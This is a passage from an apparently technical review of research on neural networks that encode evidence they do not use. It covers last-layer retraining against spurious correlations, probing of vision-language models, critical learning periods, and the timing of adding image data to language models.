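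*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced a method that both tests whether a network encodes the neglected evidence and corrects the neglect. The researchers train a network normally on data with a shortcut, then discard its last layer and keep all the other weights fixed. Next, they assemble a small labelled set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For bird photographs, this set contains equal numbers of waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. They fit a logistic regression to predict each photograph's label from the activations of the remaining network. They repeat the regression on ten random balanced subsets and use the average of the weights as the new last layer.

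The duck and pond example shows why balanced data help. Suppose the activations contain both the bird *c* and the background *s*, and the last layer computes *a*·*c* + *b*·*s*. In the balanced set, the bird always agrees with the label and the background agrees half of the time, so the margin is *a* + *b* in half of the examples and *a* − *b* in the other half. The average loss is

½·*L*(*a* + *b*) + ½·*L*(*a* − *b*).

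Because the logistic loss *L* is convex, this is never lower than *L*(*a*), so the best weight for the background is zero. In the original data, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, so for any given *a*, some positive *b* lowers the loss.

The researchers tested the method on two image datasets and two text datasets. CivilComments, the only one not yet introduced, consists of online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not.

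| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a group, such as women or Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

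The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works. The method also requires someone to know what the shortcut is and to label a few examples accordingly. Held-out examples worked considerably better than reused training examples. This is probably because the network has memorised some of the training pictures in which the shortcut fails, so their activations separate the labels without the core feature.

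In one Waterbirds experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on pictures where the background matched the bird. Without retraining, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on mixed pictures but 94% on birds against a plain grey background, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on pictures with grey backgrounds. The original last layer was evidently already using the bird, but the background outweighed it. They also found that the network's scores for a picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the duck and pond example.

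This network had an advantage because it had already been trained on ImageNet. The researchers also trained networks without that earlier training on Dominoes, a family of images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image shows the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half shows the core feature, which is a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top digit always matched the label during training, worst-group accuracy was 0%, yet a new last layer could distinguish 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy. It failed only on cars and trucks, and it could distinguish even those almost as well as possible once the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training images.

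A network can therefore encode a cue that has no influence on its answers. This may be because a convolutional network applies the same filters to every region. Filters that learn to detect pen strokes in the top half of an image also respond to strokes and outlines in the bottom half, whether or not the network needs them there. These filters would be less useful for distinguishing cars from trucks.

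### Better weights or better features?

Some training methods improve worst-group accuracy by giving extra weight to the groups on which a model does badly. Such a method could teach the network better features, or only change how the last layer weighs features that ordinary training also produces. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested these possibilities by fitting new last layers to networks trained with such methods and to networks trained ordinarily. If the methods teach better features, their networks should still have higher worst-group accuracy after the last layers are replaced.

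On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 68.8% worst-group accuracy, and the leading group-robust method reached 90.6%. With new last layers, the ordinarily trained model scored 91.1% and the group-robust model 90%. No group-robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two points on any of the six datasets. One dataset consists of chest X-rays in which most patients with a pneumothorax also have a visible chest drain, which can act as a shortcut. The group-robust methods had mostly found better weights for features that ordinary training also learned.

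Pretraining mattered much more. Starting from a stronger pretrained network, Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% on Waterbirds with ordinary training and a new last layer. It is therefore unclear how much the networks learned about birds from the Waterbirds pictures. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, fitted a new last layer to a network before and after it trained on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the worse of the two backgrounds was about 93% with the original ImageNet features and 95.0% after training.

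Waterbirds mainly shows that training with a shortcut did not destroy features the network already had, so it is weak evidence that a network learns core features despite a shortcut. The Dominoes networks started without such features, so they are better evidence that a network can keep learning them while a shortcut is available.

### When a new last layer is not enough

Image classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture more than shape. When shown pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, a standard network relied on shape in 21.4% of its decisions. That figure rose to 34.0% when Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer on images whose original textures had been replaced with painterly styles. Training the entire network on those images had raised it to 81.4%. The new last layer produced only about a fifth of that increase, so most of the preference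 for texture lay deeper in the network, or at least out of reach of a linear classifier.

A perfect shortcut can also leave the core feature only partly encoded. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, combined digits with photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs, and labelled each image by its photograph. In training, the digit 1 always appeared with a car or a cat, and the other digit with a truck or a dog. The digit therefore narrowed the answer to two classes, and the network only had to tell vehicles from animals to choose between them.

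The network learned little more from the photographs than to tell vehicles from animals. When Du paired digits and photographs freely, it made that distinction correctly 96.83% of the time but chose the right one of the four labels only 49.24% of the time. It classified 99% of the dogs paired with the digit 1 as cats. A new last layer raised four-label accuracy to 68.12%, while a network trained only on the photographs reached 87.75%.

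Du's figures also allow an estimate of how much finer detail the activations contained. Among images where the network got the broad category right, it chose correctly between the two vehicles or the two animals about 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The new last layer raised this to 70%, compared with 89% for the network trained on photographs alone. The new last layer therefore achieved about half of the photograph-trained network's improvement over guessing.

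This is what we would expect from gradient starvation. The digit removed most of the learning signal for telling cars from trucks, but not for telling vehicles from animals. Du suggests that intermediate layers may have lost some of the finer information, which would fit the finding in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* that deep layers contribute mostly by discarding the core feature. But training a new last layer tests only the final activations, so finding out whether earlier layers ever held the information would require probing them too.

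### A noisy core feature

Imperfect shortcuts can also defeat the method, depending on how reliable the core feature is. In the mathematical model of Ye and colleagues, the label equals a signal from the core feature plus random noise with standard deviation η_core. During training, the shortcut equals the label plus noise with standard deviation η_spu. The best linear prediction on the training data gives the core feature a share

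α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of the weight, and the shortcut the rest. If the shortcut is twice as noisy as the core feature, α is 0.8. If the core feature is twice as noisy, α is 0.2.

A network with a single hidden unit might learn the mixture 0.2 × core + 0.8 × shortcut. If the shortcut contains no information about the label in new data, its part of the mixture is only noise. The last layer could multiply the unit's activation by 5 to restore the core feature to full strength, but this would also add four times the shortcut's noise. A smaller factor would add less noise but recover less of the core feature. The last layer can't separate the two features because the hidden unit has already combined them. In the parity networks of Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, largely separate units handled the two features.

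For a two-layer linear network with unlimited training data, the researchers proved that retraining works well if the core feature is much less noisy than the shortcut. The error after long training is at most 1 + (η_core/η_spu)² times the lowest possible error, where η is a feature's noise level. If the core feature is half as noisy as the shortcut, the error is at most 25% above the lowest possible. If the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, they proved that the error must exceed the lowest possible error by an amount that can grow with the same ratio.

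Experiments on larger networks followed this pattern. On Dominoes images with photographs as the core feature, the researchers varied how often each half disagreed with the label, from 0% to 20%. They compared how well a new last layer did on a network pretrained on ImageNet, before and after training the network on these images. Training improved the result by up to 6.7 points when the core feature was reliable, but worsened it by up to 12 points when the core feature was noisy and the shortcut was reliable.

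In the Waterbirds training pictures, the bird always matches the label and the background matches it in 95% of cases. These conditions favor last-layer retraining. The researchers then changed labels so that the bird matched in only 90% of the pictures, while the background still matched in 95%. After training on these pictures, the network with a new last layer scored 87.6%, about 5.5 points less than it did with a new last layer but without that training. Training here had removed or weakened evidence that the network encoded at the start.

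As a remedy, they freeze a quarter of the pretrained network's features before training begins. They choose these features without using the labels, based on the main directions in which the network's activations vary. Ordinary training then changes the other three quarters, and a new last layer can use both sets. This method scored 92.4% on the noisy Waterbirds data and 94.5% on the clean data, where ordinary training scored slightly higher.

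The result is relevant to the BRAF case. If the tissue contains a faint trace of the mutation, but this trace predicts BRAF status less reliably than MSI does, training would make the network rely more on MSI and might weaken whatever it already encoded about the trace. A new last layer fitted to patients with the same MSI status could then fail to predict BRAF status even though the slides contain some evidence of it.

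### Comparing a model with its own encoder

In most vision-language models, a small network called a projector converts the vision encoder's activations into a form the language model accepts. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared whole models' answers with answers they obtained directly from the encoders. They used four encoders, each connected to Vicuna v1.5, an open language model from 2023. The models' developers had kept the encoders fixed while training the projector, so each encoder was the same whether tested alone or as part of a model.

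The tasks required little knowledge beyond what the pictures showed. In the matching tasks, one image has a marked reference point and another has four candidate points. To get the encoder's answer, the researchers compared its activations at the reference point with those at each candidate and chose the most similar candidate. The figures below are for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.

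| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in two pictures of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match corresponding parts of similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Choose the closer of two objects | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Choose the picture in the same art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
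| Find the odd object among three or four | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

The whole model did worse than its encoder on every task, and on most of them it did no better than guessing. The distribution of its answers was much the same with and without an image, and on several tasks it chose option A far more often than the other options. The pattern was similar for the other three encoders and for three more widely used models, Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders had trained together with the language model. These models are now old, so the gap may be a different size in current ones.

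Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that visual information deteriorates as it passes through the model. To test this, they repeated the direct comparison of activations on four of the tasks, after the projector and after each layer of the language model. The results generally held up until the last layer, where some fell sharply. This late loss hardly matters for the answer, because the model can use the image's activations from earlier layers when it processes the words of the question and answer.

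The models might also have misunderstood the questions. To check this, the researchers put up to ten trainable vectors in front of the prompt and tuned them on 1,000 examples of the task, leaving the model itself unchanged. This is like searching for a better wording, but more flexible. Accuracy improved only slightly and stayed well below the encoder's.

The remaining possible cause was the language model's ability to use what it received. The researchers separately fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters (16.7 million) in each. On most tasks, tuning the language model helped most. It also increased attention to the marked points, which tuning the other parts didn't do consistently, and reduced the bias towards certain options. On the task of matching points in a scene, about 49% of the original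 model's answers would have had to move to another option to match the distribution of correct answers. This figure was 12% after tuning the language model, compared with 36% after tuning the projector and 50% after tuning the encoder. The model improved less at finding the odd object, perhaps because the training images differed from the test images.

The experiment shows that the model could improve without changes to the encoder. It is less clear whether the language model could already do the tasks. The direct comparison is given the positions of the points and a suitable procedure for comparing them, whereas the language model has to find the points, match them to the letters in the question and compare activations from two images. The failure of the tuned prompts suggests that the language model still had to learn part of this procedure before it could use the encoded evidence, since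 a model that only needed the right instruction should have benefited more.

### Does decodable mean usable?

A common objection to all such findings is that the probe, rather than the model, may have learned the task. With enough parameters and examples, a probe could learn to tell cars from trucks directly from pixels, so its success doesn't by itself show that the model has learned to distinguish them.

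The objection is weak against last-layer retraining. The new layer has the same form as the one it replaces, so successful retraining produces a working model that uses the evidence. The new layer also can't make up for poor activations, as its failures on Dominoes and in Du's experiment show. But good activations may predate the training under study, so comparison with the network before that training is an important control. Without it, readers might attribute all of the 95% on Waterbirds to training on birds.

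For vision-language models, Fu and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing activations directly on every task except depth, which needed a trained probe. Direct comparison works when similarity answers the question, but a question such as which way an arrow points has no obvious similarity to compute. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) had to train probes for such questions in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, and their study shows how a probe can mislead.

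In one study, researchers generated diagrams of five lettered shapes connected by arrows and asked four models about them. Qwen3-VL-8B named the colour of a given shape correctly 95.5% of the time, but identified an arrow's direction correctly only 53.9% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The other three models also scored about 50% on direction.

The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of single image patches and single words of the question. At first, some probes scored 100% for the wrong reason. A probe for the colour of shape A would output whatever colour its patch contained, whether or not the patch showed A. To prevent this, the researchers added an equal number of diagrams in which the probed shape or arrow was missing, and required the probe to label it as absent. They trained the probes on diagrams with random layouts and tested them on fixed layouts that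 had not occurred in training, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising positions.

With these controls, probes could hardly recover arrow direction from single patches in the vision encoder. In the language model, probes could decode it at the words of the question that named the two shapes, and this remained true through the last layer. The language model had evidently gathered the information from several patches, yet its answers were still close to guessing. The researchers report a similar gap for whether a path leads from A to B through another shape, but those probes were only slightly better than chance. With 200 test diagrams per layout, a small margin at a single position could be luck.

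On flowcharts, Qwen3-VL-8B scored exactly 50% on direction. Probes could again recover the direction, but from the question's words they could do so clearly only in the middle layers. The information seems to have faded before it could affect the answer, rather than lasting to the end and going unused.

### Testing use by intervening

To check whether a model uses what a probe finds, Yoshida and colleagues took every patch where the probe beat chance and replaced its activation with an average one. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random patches, since replacing any activations might disrupt the model. For flowcharts, in one middle layer of the encoder, targeting the patches with colour information lowered accuracy on colour questions by 77 points more than targeting random ones, so the model was clearly using information at those positions.

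For arrow direction, the difference was never more than two points. This doesn't show whether the model uses the evidence, because its accuracy was already close to chance and could hardly fall. Removing activations can confirm that a model uses evidence, but it can't show whether the model could learn to use evidence it currently neglects. Testing this requires changing only the parts of the model that come after the encoded evidence, as last-layer retraining does in classifiers and as Fu and colleagues did when they tuned the language model. The more parameters are changed, the harder it is to tell whether the change made an existing ability usable or taught a new one.

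A model might never have learned to report the direction of arrows because few of its training examples describe it. Yoshida and colleagues searched the text of the public training data for LLaVA-1.5, one of the four models they studied. Only 161 of 558,128 examples in the first stage of training described the direction of an arrow, and 646 of 665,298 in the second. They think this scarcity may be one reason for the poor answers on direction, but they leave open whether other models' training data are similar.

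### When visual information does get lost

Fu and colleagues kept the encoders fixed in their main comparison, so training couldn't damage them. Many developers instead fine-tune the encoder together with the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examines LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose encoder was fine-tuned from one called SigLIP. The paper compares the original SigLIP with what the language model receives from the fine-tuned version on six tasks, such as outlining objects and finding corresponding points in two images.

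The original encoder did better on all six tasks. On the task of outlining objects of a named class, for example, it scored 59.1 and the fine-tuned version scored 51.1, where 100 is perfect overlap. The researchers measured the fine-tuned version after the projector, so the projector may have caused part of the drop.

The language model then partly made up for the weak visual features, presumably by combining information from different patches. The best set of attention values for the image patches beat the language model's input on all six tasks and the original SigLIP on three. For finding corresponding points, the score rose from 36.9 at the input to 46.1, compared with 41.6 for the original SigLIP. But these figures are the best results from all layers and attention heads, so they are an upper estimate of what is easily available.

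In the outlining tasks, the quality of the values peaked about halfway through the language model, then dropped steeply. Some of what remained in the late layers was harmful. Liu and colleagues identified image keys that hardly varied between pictures and blocked the text from attending to them in the last ten layers. This raised the score on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, from 78.1 to 81.2 without any training. Blocking such keys in early layers made the model much worse, so they evidently do something useful there.

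Information about the task can also improve the encoding. In these models the image comes before the question, and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the image's activations don't depend on what the user asks. Adding a sentence before the image saying that it showed a motorway at night raised the score for outlining objects in such scenes from 63.4 to 68.2. A sentence that wrongly described a city street by day lowered it to 62.1.

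To estimate how many errors come from unused information, Liu and colleagues compared a model's answer to each question with the answer from the model's own image values. The table gives the results for three tasks.

| Task | Guessing | Model correct | Image values correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | 50% | 53.8% | 81.1% | 12.9% |
| Visual similarity | 50% | 79.3% | 91.1% | 2.2% |
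| Corresponding points | 25% | 36.0% | 41.0% | 56.5% |

On art style, the values were right and the model was wrong on a third of all questions. The paper describes this as a possible gain of 33.3 points, but always following the values would gain only 27, because the model is sometimes right when they are wrong. On corresponding points, the values were right and the model was wrong on only 7.5% of all questions, and both were wrong on more than half. This fits the results of Fu and colleagues on a similar task. In their model built on SigLIP, the encoder scored 39.1% and the whole model 30.4%, a much smaller gap than with DINOv2.

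The same model may therefore need different remedies for different tasks. Teaching the language model to use the values it already has could help a lot with art style. For corresponding points, it would correct at most about one in eight of the model's errors, and further progress would probably need an encoder that represents the evidence better.

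## Does evidence neglected early in training stay neglected?

A linear classifier recovers completely when its dominant cue stops predicting the label, as long as training continues, but a deep network may not. In several experiments, a disturbance early in training left a network less accurate even after many more rounds of normal training. Researchers call this sensitive early phase a critical period, a term from biology. Covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life can permanently impair its vision in that eye, while covering it later does much less harm.

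### Starting with blurred pictures

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a cataract by first training an image classifier on blurred pictures. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. For the first epochs (passes through the training data), they shrank each picture to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. They then trained the network on sharp pictures for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp pictures. A 40-epoch blur did the most damage around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising fast, and little or none later in training.

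Networks that began with upside-down pictures or shuffled class labels soon caught up. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the pictures. The harm therefore depends on what the network learns during that period, not just on the training time it loses. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred pictures learns that pictures have no fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about pictures.

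To locate the damage, the researchers estimated how strongly the output depends on the weights in each layer. The middle layers mattered most with sharp pictures, while the top layer mattered most with blurred ones. The balance shifted back to the middle layers when the blur ended early, but hardly changed when it ended late. This fits the idea that the later layers had learned to work without fine detail, and that the earlier layers then never learned to extract it. But the measurement is only correlated with the damage, so it can't establish the cause.

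### One blurred half

In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) tested what happens when a network has a good source and a poor one. They split each CIFAR-10 picture down the middle and fed each half into its own pathway, built from the early layers of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The network added the activations of the two pathways and processed the sum in shared layers. The researchers trained it with only the right half blurred for a varying number of epochs, then with both halves sharp for 180 more. The halves are equally informative on average, so any lasting reliance on the left half over the right must come from the blur.

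To measure this preference, they introduced relative source variance. Let *f*ᵢ(*a*, *b*) be the activation of unit *i* for left half *a* and right half *b*. The source variance of the left half is the variance of this activation when *b* stays fixed and many different left halves take the place of *a*:

SVᵢ(*A*, *b*) = Var(*f*ᵢ(*A*, *B*) | *B* = *b*).

The source variance of the right half, SVᵢ(*B*, *a*), works the same way with *a* fixed. The relative source variance is

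RSVᵢ(*a*, *b*) = (SVᵢ(*A*, *b*) − SVᵢ(*B*, *a*)) / (SVᵢ(*A*, *b*) + SVᵢ(*B*, *a*)).

The relative source variance is +1 for a unit that responds only to the left half, −1 for one that responds only to the right half, and 0 for one that responds equally to both. Suppose a unit adds three times a signal from the left to a signal from the right, and each signal has a variance of 1. The two variances are then 9 and 1, and the relative source variance is 0.8.

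After normal training, the units just before the final classification layer had values around 0. After a long period of blur in the right half of the images, nearly all of these units responded only to the left half, even though the right half had been sharp for the last 180 epochs. Accuracy also fell as the blur lasted longer, but far less than one might expect from the change in the units. The network can often recognise a car or a horse from the left half alone, so it loses only the accuracy that the right half would have added.

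Relative source variance is a ratio, so a unit that barely affects the answer counts as much as one that decides it. Kleinman and colleagues therefore also estimated how much information about the class the network could provide from each half alone. For this estimate, they blanked out each half at random in 10% of cases throughout training. After a long enough blur, they could no longer decode the class from the right half.

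Gradient starvation alone does not easily explain this result. When the left half is blank, it can't reduce the loss, so the right pathway should receive a strong learning signal. The network may have memorised those training examples instead of learning general features from them, like the networks that memorised the exceptions to a shortcut. The right pathway may also have become harder to train.

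### Sources that start out unrelated

In another experiment, both halves were sharp from the start but came from different pictures. The label matched one of the two pictures, chosen at random, and during this phase the network had a separate output for each half. It could therefore learn to recognise objects in either half but gained nothing from combining them. The researchers then switched to matching halves and a joint output. After a long mismatched phase, the units divided into two groups, one for each half, and hardly any responded to both. Final accuracy fell again, but by less than with the blur.

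It is possible to state exactly what such a network can't do. The final layer computes a weighted sum of its units. If every unit depends on only one half, the score for each class has the form

*g*(left half) + *h*(right half).

The network can still add up evidence, so a wheel on each side makes "car" more likely than one wheel would. But it can't use a feature that exists only when the two sides are combined, such as an outline that continues across the middle. Adding up evidence is evidently almost enough to classify CIFAR-10 images.

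Kleinman and colleagues expected combinations to matter more for video. They trained a transformer to recognise 400 kinds of human action from two frames of a clip, so movement between the frames could help. For 20 of the 120 epochs, the two frames came from unrelated clips, and the label matched only one of them. Final accuracy fell by up to 20%, depending on when this happened. The researchers conclude that the network lost the ability to use the relation between the frames.

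The accuracy figures do not fully support that conclusion. The mismatched epochs appear to have replaced normal ones, whereas the networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments always received 180 normal epochs afterwards. The network also had no information about which frame a label referred to, which may have harmed its recognition of single frames as well. Testing the final models on single frames would have helped to separate these effects.

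A different training objective largely prevented the damage. The researchers hid 75% of the patches in the two frames and trained the transformer to reconstruct them. This training lasted 800 epochs, 200 of them with unrelated frames, and was followed by 20 epochs of fine-tuning on the action labels. The disturbance affected the final accuracy much less. A plausible reason is that one frame often shows what is hidden in the other, so combining them continues to improve reconstruction even if a single frame would be enough to classify the action.

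But the reconstruction network also trained for longer and at a different learning rate, received no misleading labels, and always had matching frames during fine-tuning. The experiment supports reconstruction as a way to make training more robust, though it doesn't show which of these differences was responsible. It also shows that units responding mainly to one frame aren't necessarily a sign of damage. The reconstruction network had many such units even when no disturbance had occurred, and fine-tuning changed this only slightly.

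### Why depth matters

Kleinman and colleagues found that the blur did more lasting harm in deeper networks, and a simple theory suggests why. Consider a linear network with one layer, which multiplies each input *x*ₖ by a weight *w*ⱼₖ and adds the results to produce output *j*. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the loss is the squared error, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to

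*c*ⱼₖ − *w*ⱼₖ,

where *c*ⱼₖ is the correlation between the input and the desired output. No other weight appears in this expression, so disabling one source has no effect on how the network learns another. The two cues in the earlier linear classifier did affect each other, but they always agreed and were therefore perfectly correlated.

A second layer changes this, even without any nonlinear function between the layers. The network now learns combinations of sources, each with a strength *a* that grows from a small starting value *a*₀ towards a final value *s*:

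*a*(*t*) = *s*·exp(2*st*/τ) / (exp(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀),

where *t* is time and τ depends on the learning rate. The larger *s* is, the sooner the growth begins. Suppose that one output depends on two sources with correlations of 3 and 1. The network learns them as a single combination with *s* = √10, and if *a*₀ is 0.001, the weaker source reaches half its final weight at 1.3τ. Without the stronger source, *s* is only 1, and this takes until 3.5τ. In a one-layer network it takes 0.7τ in both cases. Removing one source has thus held up learning about the other, but only for a while, since the weaker source ends up with the same weight.

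Sources can also compete. In a follow-up paper, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, analysed two linear pathways that can both learn the same features. If all layers of a pathway start out equally strong, its contribution *a* to a feature grows in proportion to

*a*^(2 − 2/*D*) × (*S* − *a* − *b*),

where *D* is the number of layers, *b* the contribution of the other pathway and *S* the total that the task requires. The second factor is the remaining error, which the pathways share. The first factor favours whichever pathway is already stronger, and it does so more as *D* increases.

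A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose *S* is 10, both pathways start at 0.01, and we block pathway B until A reaches 1. After we unblock B, the pathways end up as follows.

| Layers per pathway | Final contribution of A | Final contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

With one layer, B learns as fast as A after the block ends and stays behind only by A's original head start. With three layers, A does practically all the learning. In the researchers' simulations, blocking a pathway late had a negligible effect, and blocking it midway affected only the features that neither pathway had learned yet. The network's overall output was always correct in the end, and the only permanent change was in which pathway produced it.

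Another simulation suggests that the neglected pathway could still learn. The researchers blocked B for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed one feature from A. Once they unblocked B, it learned only that feature, because A had already reduced the error on the others to zero.

The 2022 paper attributes the lasting damage in nonlinear networks to their loss, which has many valleys where gradient descent can settle. This explanation may be right, but the experiments on split pictures don't test it directly. The follow-up paper gives another possible reason, which applies even to linear networks.

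### The order of the training data

A curriculum is a deliberate order of training examples, usually from easy to hard. Showing blurred pictures before sharp ones is a crude curriculum, and Achille and colleagues found that it does no great harm if the blurred phase is short. Kleinman and colleagues studied the effect of order more precisely with matrix completion, a task in which a network sees some entries of a 100-by-100 table and has to fill in the rest. This is possible because the table is a sum of a few simple patterns. The number of patterns, called the table's rank, measures its complexity.

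The researchers trained a three-layer linear network on one table, then for 30,000 epochs on another table of rank 5. If the first table was more complex, with rank 10, a long first phase made the network permanently worse at filling in the second. If the first table had rank 2 or 5, training on it first made no difference.

This damage depended on the amount of data. With 2,000 visible entries, the network fitted them but kept some patterns from the first table, which made its predictions of the hidden entries worse. With 3,000 or 4,000, it recovered completely, however long the first phase had lasted. This is probably because many different tables fit a small number of entries, so the network can fit the data while keeping what it learned before. More entries rule out the wrong tables. The same reasoning applies to cues that always agree in training.

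Depth also mattered. The order of the tables didn't affect a one-layer network, but only because the network never learned to fill in hidden entries.

### How permanent is permanent?

In the experiments on CIFAR-10, "permanent" means the effect survived 160 or 180 epochs of normal training under particular schedules. An important part of such a schedule is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In the main experiment on split pictures, it started at 0.075 and fell by 3% per epoch. If the rate kept falling during the blur, a network given 100 epochs of blur began normal training at less than 5% of the original rate.

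The falling learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Kleinman and colleagues obtained similar results with a low fixed rate of 0.0005. Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant rate, although it lasted longer, and they found one with a different optimisation algorithm. None of these experiments shows what would happen if the learning rate were raised again after the blur was removed. The timing also varies with the network and the training settings. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes a way to identify the epoch at which critical periods emerge, mainly so that developers can save computation by dropping training techniques that need a lot of it after that point.

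A related problem occurs without corrupted data. Developers often receive new data after training a model and want to continue from its existing weights, which is called a warm start. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) describes networks trained first on part of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. They did worse on new pictures than networks trained on the full set from random weights, though the gap was smaller when the first portion was larger. A method called shrink and perturb closed the gap. It multiplies every weight by a factor below 1 and adds a little random noise before training continues, which keeps some of what the network has learned but makes the network easier to change.

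After many changes of task, a network may lose much of its ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found that the loss can be severe over a sequence of thousands of image classification tasks. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found it in agents that learn from rewards, and reduced it by replacing ReLU units with a variant called CReLU. CReLU outputs the positive and negative parts of a unit's input separately, so one of the two is active whenever the input isn't zero. This prevents units from becoming permanently inactive, but the paper notes that it doesn't stop new learning from overwriting old skills.

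Loss of plasticity and neglect of a source can look alike, because in both cases further training fails to bring a source into use. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes the critical periods in deep linear networks to one half of the network compensating for a defect in the other, not to the network becoming untrainable. The remedy for a neglected pathway that can still learn is training on examples that the favoured pathway can't solve, as in the simulation with the removed feature. If the network has lost plasticity, it needs a change to its weights or units before better examples can help much.

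### Adding images to a language model late

Kleinman and colleagues warn that networks pretrained separately on text and images may never learn to combine them, and recommend training on both from the start. Most developers of vision-language models have instead trained the language model first and added images afterward. Their models are much larger than the networks in the critical-period experiments, and text and images differ far more than the two halves of a picture used in those experiments, so the warning needs to be tested separately on vision-language models.

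The strongest claim that early neglect lasts comes from *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford. They trained each model on 1 trillion tokens. The first 0 to 800 billion tokens were text only, and the rest were half text and half image data. The later the images were introduced, the worse the models did on most visual tasks. However, the models that started on images later also received less image data. The model that had images from the start received 500 billion tokens of it, while the last one to start received only 100 billion. Less training on images could explain much of the decline.

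The researchers also compared the internals of models that had received the same amount of image training after text-only phases of different lengths. After longer text-only phases, the layers reserved for images produced smaller activations, and the models paid less attention to image tokens. The paper calls this "vision laziness". Neither measurement shows how much the answers depended on the image, because attention weights are a poor guide to that and layers with smaller activations may still affect the answers just as much.

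A larger comparison held the amount of image data constant. Two models with 13.5 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, one with images throughout and the other with images only in the last 40% of training. The first averaged 41.4% on tests of visual understanding and the second 40.7%. The second did slightly better on one of the tests of image generation. The comparison may not have been well matched, because image data made up half of all tokens and wouldn't fit into the last 40% of training unless the later batches were larger. Even at face value, the difference is too small to suggest that a late start prevents a model from learning to use images.

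The same paper describes models trained on text, image understanding and image generation one after another, in all six orders. On visual tasks, none of them did as well as models trained on all three together, and mixing in 12.5% of earlier data helped only a little. These results mostly concern forgetting, because a model that no longer practises a skill tends to lose it. They don't show that a model can't learn a skill well late in training.

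An earlier study, *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025), suggests the opposite. Keh, Mercat and colleagues took snapshots of a language model with 1.4 billion parameters at different points in its text training. They trained each snapshot on 28 billion more tokens, a tenth of them image captions, and then fine-tuned it on questions about images. Up to 80% of the way through text training, starting image training later gave better results on both visual and text tasks. The later snapshots had also received more training in total, so the result doesn't prove that images should come late, but it does show that trillions of tokens of text alone needn't make a model worse at learning from images.

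Starting from the finished language model worked less well, with an average about 2% below that of the 80% snapshot. The finished model's learning rate had fallen almost to zero, so the researchers had to raise it again, whereas the 80% snapshot continued on its original schedule. They point out that this difference could have affected the result, so the lower average isn't clear evidence that a critical period had ended.

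Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, kept the total amounts of text and captions fixed and varied only when the captions began. The table shows their results for a 1-billion-parameter model. MME and GQA are tests with questions about images. Lower losses are better.

| Steps on text alone | Caption loss | Text loss | MME | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 3.03 | 70.6% | 41.3% |
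| 4,000 | 0.96 | 3.04 | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| 16,000 | 0.93 | 3.08 | 71.2% | 41.6% |
| 24,000 | 0.90 | 3.16 | 70.9% | 41.6% |
| 32,000 | 0.87 | 5.85 | 68.4% | 42.1% |

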